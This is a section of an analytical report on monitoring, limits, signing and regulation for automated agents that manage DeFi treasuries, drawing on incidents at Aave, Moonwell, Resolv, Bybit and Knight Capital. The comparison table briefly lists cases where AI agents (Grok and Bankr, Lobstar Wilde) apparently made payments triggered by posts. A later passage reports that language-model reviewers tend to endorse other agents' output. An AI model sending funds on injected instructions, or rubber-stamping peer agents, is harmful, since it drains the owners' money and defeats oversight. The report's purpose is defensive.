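These judgements assume that someone had set up each tool with the relevant danger in mind. This makes the tools look more effective than they would have been in practice, since most operators learned of the danger from the loss.

| Case | Permissions and caps | Simulation | Second signer | Timelock with veto | Monitor with automatic stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
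| MakerDAO auctions, 2020 | Reduced: fewer auctions at once | Unknown: shows the flaw, not the turnout | No effect: bids were valid | No effect: delayed the repair | Reduced: pause when bids near zero |
| AAVE loan, 2026 | Reduced: smaller loan | Unknown: thin trading was already public | No effect: nothing to approve | No effect: nothing to veto | No effect: the sale would only come later |
| Stream, 2025 | Reduced: cap per issuer | No effect: loss was off-chain | Unknown: people had approved xUSD | Unknown: the reviewer needed private facts | Reduced: days of warning |
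| rsETH theft, 2026 | Reduced: lower deposit cap | No effect: tokens were genuine | Prevented, if a second verifier had independent data | Prevented, if large releases had waited | Reduced: missing reserves showed at once |
| Aave interest rate, 2026 | Unknown: a floor might not have kept depositors | Unknown: the cut was deliberate | Unknown: depends on the signer's view | Unknown: depends on the reviewer's view | Unknown: benefit of a higher rate unproven |
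| Aave price cap, 2026 | No effect: the tighter limit made it worse | Prevented: shows the wrong price | Prevented, if the signer compared prices | Prevented, if someone compared prices | Reduced at best: losses began in the same block |
| Moonwell oracle, 2026 | Reduced: a cap cut stopped new loans | Prevented: shows $1.12 | No effect: reviewers approved it | No effect: nobody noticed | Reduced: fewer late liquidations |
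| Resolv, 2026 | Reduced: limits on minting and inflows | No effect: the code worked as written | Prevented, if the thief lacked the second key | Prevented, if large mints had waited | Reduced: closes vaults to new money |
| Lobstar Wilde, 2026 | Prevented: payment limit | Prevented, if compared with the $320 request | Prevented: a person sees the amount | Prevented, if large payments had waited | No effect: one payment, already final |
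| Grok and Bankr, 2026 | Prevented: $500 limit | No effect: the payment matched the order | Prevented, but only by blocking every payment | No effect: no owner to veto | No effect: one payment, already final |

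## What an operator needs to see, and how soon

Faulty updates at Aave and Moonwell did most of their damage before anyone could have read an alert, but after the Resolv hack, vaults kept losing money for hours. This table divides each response into noticing the problem, choosing a remedy and carrying it out. All the agents in the table follow fixed rules.

| Case | Damage time | Noticing | Deciding | Executing |
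|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakerDAO auctions, 2020 | About 11 hours | Same day | Same day | At least 24 hours, because of a timelock |
| Aave interest rate, February 2026 | Unknown | Public report after 11 days | No agreement that there was a fault | The agent raised the rate itself after 14 hours |
| Moonwell oracle, February 2026 | Mostly 4 minutes | Within 4 minutes | Within the same 4 minutes | Cap: at once; oracle: 5 days |
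| Aave price cap, March 2026 | 2 minutes | Minutes | About 2 h 20 min, to find the cause | 1 h 43 min |
| Resolv's own contracts, March 2026 | At least 1 h 20 min | Immediate, according to Resolv | About 2 hours | About 1 hour, to collect signatures |
| Re7's vaults after the Resolv hack | Up to 10 hours at other curators | 25 min | Part of the next 16 min | Rest of those 16 min |
| rsETH loans, April 2026 | Under 1 h 17 min | Part of 1 h 17 min | Part of 1 h 17 min | Rest of 1 h 17 min |

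It is unclear when Moonwell's losses ended. MEXC dates the liquidations to 14–18 February, but the faulty oracle did not go live until the 15th, so those dates are probably the period Moonwell reviewed.

### Losses that attention could have reduced

Only a limit or a test set up beforehand could have prevented most of the losses from Aave's price cap and Moonwell's oracle. Rekt's *Aave* reports that the new price cap was executed one block after it was submitted, with no manual review. An operator who responded within one minute would still have been too late to stop the first liquidations. The rsETH theft left a little more time, but the attacker had finished borrowing before the first freeze.

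Curators could have saved much more after the Resolv hack if they had been paying attention. *When a Single Key Unlocks a Crisis* cites Chaos Labs' finding that outsiders warned curators within five minutes, but many curators took about an hour to act. Gauntlet's vaults began supplying the broken market twenty minutes after the first mint. A curator acting on an early warning would therefore have had about fifteen minutes to close the route before any of that money moved.

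Resolv might also have stopped the second mint, depending on when it happened. Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv’s $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack* gives Resolv's own times of 02:21 for the first mint, 03:41 for the second and 05:16 for the pause. *Resolv USR Exploit* puts the second mint only four minutes after the first. If Resolv's times are right, a pause within 80 minutes of the first mint would have prevented the second, which created 30 million USR. At 40 cents each, near the top of the price range after the crash, those tokens would have fetched at most $12 million.

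Better monitoring would have helped little with MakerDAO or Moonwell's oracle, because contributors identified the problem quickly but had to wait for permission to fix it. At Resolv, the delay came from deciding what to do and collecting signatures. An operator should therefore measure how long each stage of its response takes before paying for faster alerts.

Outsiders often gave the first public warning. The Block's *Resolv's USR stablecoin depegs after attacker mints 80 million unbacked tokens* credits the X account YieldsAndMore with the first warning, and Rekt credits LTV Protocol with first reporting Aave's wrong price. Operators can't act on every rumour, but checking one against the blockchain takes a minute or two.

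### Seven things to watch

| What the operator needs | Failure it would have revealed | Public on-chain | Off-chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action and its simulated effect | Aave's price cap, Moonwell's oracle | Changes awaiting a vote or a timelock | What the agent plans before it publishes anything |
| The gap between oracle and market price | Resolv, Moonwell's oracle | Oracle prices and exchange pools | Prices on centralised exchanges |
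| The cost of selling the position now | The large AAVE loan | Pool reserves | Quotes from trading firms |
| Exposure by final counterparty | Stream | Borrowers' addresses and collateral | Owners of addresses, fund managers' positions |
| Utilisation and withdrawable cash | The ether shortages on Aave | All current figures | What large depositors plan to do |
| The agent's published rule against its output | Aave's interest rate | Every output | Internal settings and input data |
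| Who can stop the agent, and how fast | Resolv's slow pause, Moonwell's vote | Roles, required signatures, timelocks | Whether the signers are reachable |

A simulated effect is useful only if it is described in terms a person can judge. According to Chaos Labs, Aave's faulty update contained a ratio of 1.1919 and a timestamp of 1772535647. Neither number looks wrong. The error would have been obvious from a message such as "The price of wstETH will fall by 2.85% and these 34 accounts will become unsafe".

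The right alarm level for the oracle gap depends on the loans in the market:

- If the oracle undervalues collateral, a sound loan becomes open to liquidation at a gap of 1 − 1 ÷ health factor. For a health factor of 1.03, that is 2.9%.
- If it overvalues collateral, traders can profit once the market price falls below the oracle price times the liquidation threshold. In Resolv's main market, that took a gap of 8.5%.
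- If it undervalues a token that people can borrow, they can profit once the market price exceeds the oracle price by more than 1 ÷ borrowing limit − 1.

The last case happened to Moonwell in October 2025. Anthias Labs reports that the trader borrowed at 85–88% of the collateral's value, so the trade became profitable when the oracle was 14–18% behind the market. A 2% alarm therefore makes sense for a market full of leveraged loops but would go off too often where borrowers keep wide margins.

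Some oracle errors are so large that a limit can catch them without careful calibration. In November 2025, Moonwell's oracle valued one wrsETH at about 1.65 million ether, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*. That is about $5.8 billion, although some accounts give $5.8 million. Any sensible upper limit in the contract would have rejected that price.

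An operator also can't use the gap to detect an attacker who moves the market itself, as happened in the MAMO attack on Moonwell in August 2026. The cost of selling the collateral would have been a better warning, because lenders can't recover a large loan by selling an asset that hardly trades.

Even ether can be hard to sell on some networks. In June 2026, LlamaRisk (2026) found that a seller on the Mantle network could exchange only $14,600 of ether for a dollar token at a price impact of 5.5%. Borrowers there owed about $11 million in dollar tokens against ether collateral, 750 times that amount. A liquidator could move the ether to Ethereum and sell it there, but would bear the risk that its price falls in the meantime.

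An operator can remain exposed to a failed firm through another firm's token. According to *Resolv USR Exploit*, Stream still had 13.6 million RLP, Resolv's riskier token, on Morpho in March 2026, four months after Stream collapsed. The largest RLP market held about 16 million RLP as collateral, so Stream was probably the main borrower there. An operator who had stopped accepting Stream's xUSD as collateral could still have been lending to Stream.

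Cash in a pool can drain in steps. Late on 14 February 2026, one address withdrew $139 million of ether from Aave. LlamaRisk found that another large withdrawal had occurred seven hours earlier, when utilisation was already above its target. An alarm on the earlier withdrawal would have given other depositors those seven hours to leave.

An operator can check an agent's output without knowing all its settings. The published formula for Aave's interest-rate agent could only raise the slope during a shortage, whatever the private speed setting k was, so the February cut to the slope contradicted the formula. This check can't show whether a departure from the formula was a mistake, so the operator also needs a dated log of manual changes and skipped updates.

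The list of people who can stop an agent goes out of date. Both firms that signed manual corrections to Aave's risk agents left in April 2026, shortly before the rsETH theft. An operator can look up which addresses can sign on the blockchain, but needs a drill to find out how long their owners take to do it.

For a language-model agent, the operator should also save every prompt, tool call and tool response somewhere the agent can't edit. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues that the market must be able to establish who authorised an action, what mandate limited it, which counterparty the agent chose and whether that counterparty delivered, and to reconstruct the action afterwards. Although this is a proposal rather than a test result, the Grok theft supports it. The blockchain recorded the payment, but the post that caused it disappeared within minutes.

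### Alert thresholds for a $20 million treasury

Suppose a fixed-rule agent manages $20 million in three vaults. These figures are made up:

- Vault A holds $10 million of the treasury's money and lends in a market with $400 million of deposits, of which $48 million is available as cash.
- Vault B holds $6 million and lends in a market with $60 million of deposits and $9 million in cash.
- Vault C holds $4 million, as shares worth $1 each. It takes a week to redeem them, so the quick way out is an exchange pool with $50 million of shares and $50 million of dollars.

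In a drill, an alarm reaches a person within 15 minutes, that person spends 15 minutes deciding, and collecting two signatures takes another 30, for a total response time of one hour.

For vaults A and B, the alarm has to go off while there is still enough cash for the treasury to withdraw after others have taken theirs:

alarm level = the treasury's holding + the largest other depositor's holding + normal outflow in a crisis × response time

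The middle term covers one sudden withdrawal, like the $139 million one at Aave. If the largest other depositor in Vault A's market has $15 million and others withdraw $10 million an hour, the alarm level is 10 + 15 + 10, or $35 million of cash. That is about 91% utilisation, and the market can lose $13 million of cash before the alarm goes off.

In Vault B's market, the largest other depositor has $5 million and the outflow is $2 million an hour. The alarm level is therefore 6 + 5 + 2, or $13 million, but the market has only $9 million in available cash, so the alarm would sound from the first day. Withdrawing half the money doesn't solve this, because each dollar withdrawn lowers both the alarm level and the available cash by a dollar. The operator should withdraw the whole $6 million while it still can. This gives up $300,000 a year in interest, at 5%. Moving the money to Vault A would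 keep the interest but put 80% of the treasury in one vault.

For Vault C, the danger is that others sell first. If they have already sold shares worth S million dollars at the starting price, the constant-product formula gives the treasury

50 × 50 × 4 ÷ ((50 + S) × (54 + S)) million dollars

If no one else is selling, the agent receives $3.70 million and loses about $300,000. If the operator will accept a loss of $500,000, others can sell up to $1.49 million before the agent does. At $1 million of sales an hour, others sell $1 million during the one-hour response, so the alarm must go off by the time they have sold $490,000. At that point the pool's price has fallen by only 1.9%.

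The thresholds change sharply with response time:

| Response time | Vault A: alarm when cash reaches | Vault B: alarm when cash reaches | Vault C: alarm when price falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute, automatic | $25.2 million | $11.0 million (already below) | 5.6% |
| One hour | $35 million | $13 million (already below) | 1.9% |
| Three hours, at night | $55 million (already below) | $17 million (already below) | No level works |

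An operator who responds slowly needs a more sensitive alarm and will get more false alarms. Beyond a certain delay, no alarm is early enough, and the treasury has to reduce its holding. With a three-hour response and the same percentage loss, the treasury could keep at most about $900,000 in Vault C.

Vault A is a good candidate for automatic withdrawal to the treasury's own wallet, because a false alarm that leaves the $10 million earning nothing for three days costs only about $4,100. Selling the shares in Vault C costs up to $500,000, while keeping them through a fall to 26 cents, as happened to Stream's xUSD, costs almost $3 million. Selling at every alarm is therefore worthwhile only if more than about one alarm in six is real. During the day, it is worth having someone there who can tell a real run from a brief dip, but at night the operator has to either hold less or risk a costly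 false sale.

These formulas are only as accurate as the outflow they assume. Past withdrawals give a starting estimate, but a run can be faster than any before it.

### How well people watch machines

People are bad at monitoring agents, which is dull work that almost never reveals a fault. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), participants in a flight simulation steered and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about four-fifths. They did well in both conditions if monitoring the gauges was their only task.

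A treasury manager with other duties is in the worst of these positions, because a good agent is reliable for months. The experiment used short laboratory sessions, so its percentages won't carry over to a finance team. Its results are still a reason to run drills with planted faults, and not to count somebody who glances at a dashboard between meetings as a safeguard.

Frequent false alarms can lead operators to ignore real ones. Sendelbach and Funk (2013) report in *Alarm Fatigue* that 72–99% of clinical alarms are false. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found in laboratory tests that most people respond to an alarm about as often as it has been right. If that holds for blockchain monitors, an operator using GenDetect, where 28% of alerts were attacks, would ignore most alerts, including most of the real ones. Alerts that require action should therefore be few, and the rest can go into a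 daily summary.

Warnings that look like routine mail can go unread, as happened at the brokerage Knight Capital. On 1 August 2012, faulty software sent millions of unintended stock orders and cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

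Adding a language model as a second reviewer may not help much. CFA Institute's *The Self-Driving Portfolio* (2026), a review of research on investment systems that use many language-model agents, reports that reviewing agents tend to endorse what other agents produce, especially when they share the same model. It also cites evidence that portfolios built by language models do well in calm markets and worse in volatile ones. Some of this research is from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. But a more capable model wouldn't fix the part of the reviewer's weakness that comes from sharing a model and inputs with the agent.

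### Signing what nobody can read

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion of ether and staked ether from the exchange Bybit, the largest crypto theft then on record. The FBI attributed it to North Korea. No autonomous agent was involved. Bybit kept the ether in a Safe wallet, where several people had to approve each transaction.

The attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer and changed the website that Bybit's staff used to prepare transactions. The website showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction sent to the staff's hardware signing devices replaced the program that ran the wallet with one the attackers controlled. The devices showed technical data that was hard to interpret, and the staff approved the transaction.

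Every signer relied on the same website, so the extra signatures added almost no independent checking. A simulation on a separate machine with separate software would have shown that the transaction would transfer control of the wallet. A rule in the wallet against that type of transaction would have blocked it even if every signer had trusted the website.

The same weakness affects operators who approve an agent's proposals one by one. If the agent writes both the transaction and the explanation, the signer is checking whether the explanation sounds reasonable. A program that decodes the transaction should produce the summary instead, and the signing device should show at least the recipient, the amount and any change of control. Approving hundreds of correct proposals also creates the conditions of the flight-simulator experiment, which is another reason to ask for signatures only on unusual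 or large transactions.

### What securities rules require

Stock markets faced a similar problem earlier, and their regulators required specific controls. The main EU rules are in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since 2018. The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted Rule 15c3-5 in 2010 and first enforced it against Knight Capital.

| | EU rules | US Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
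| Who must comply | Investment firms that trade by algorithm | Brokers and dealers with direct access to an exchange or similar venue |
| Before a trade | Price limits and maximum order values, volumes and message counts | Credit or capital limits; blocks on duplicate orders and on wrong prices or sizes |
| During trading | Real-time monitoring by the trader and by independent risk staff; alerts within five seconds | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff |
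| Stop function | Ability to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | None named in the rule |
| Every year | Self-assessment and validation | Review and certification by the chief executive |

The EU's five-second alert takes less time than one Ethereum block, but it is still too slow for an error like the one in Aave's price cap. The rules on pre-trade checks are better suited to decentralised finance. For example, a price limit of the kind both regimes require would reject a price of $1.12 for a token worth $2,200.

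The stop function is less useful for DeFi agents. Cancelling unexecuted orders stops a stock-trading algorithm from doing further harm, but an agent's earlier deposits stay in the lending markets after someone switches it off, and those markets may not have enough cash available to pay them out.

No rule in force in 2026 appears to impose the same duties on all the agents in these cases. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation requires licensed trading platforms to reject orders outside preset price and volume limits, but it excludes services that run in a fully decentralised way without an intermediary. A firm that manages clients' crypto portfolios in the EU needs a licence, and EU rules on digital resilience require it to detect abnormal activity in its computer systems. An organisation that uses its agent only to manage its own treasury isn't providing a service, so neither requirement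 would normally apply.

The EU's AI Act doesn't fill the gap. Its duty of human oversight applies to a list of high-risk uses, and the financial uses on that list are credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. CFA Institute nonetheless cites the Act for the principle that AI investment decisions must be explainable and attributable to a responsible party. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 covers brokers and dealers, so it doesn't apply to a curator that moves dollar tokens between lending pools.

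*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) treats how visible agents are to supervisors as one of the factors that determine systemic risk, in a model it does not test as a whole. Supervisors of these agents have an unusual advantage because they can already see every transaction on a public blockchain without asking for data. They still lack the agent's program, its settings and the name of the person responsible.

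SEC Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker to keep its risk controls under its own direct and exclusive control, and to certify them every year. At Aave in March 2026, Chaos Labs, Chainlink, BGD Labs and the token holders each had a part in the price cap, so no single firm could have signed that certificate.
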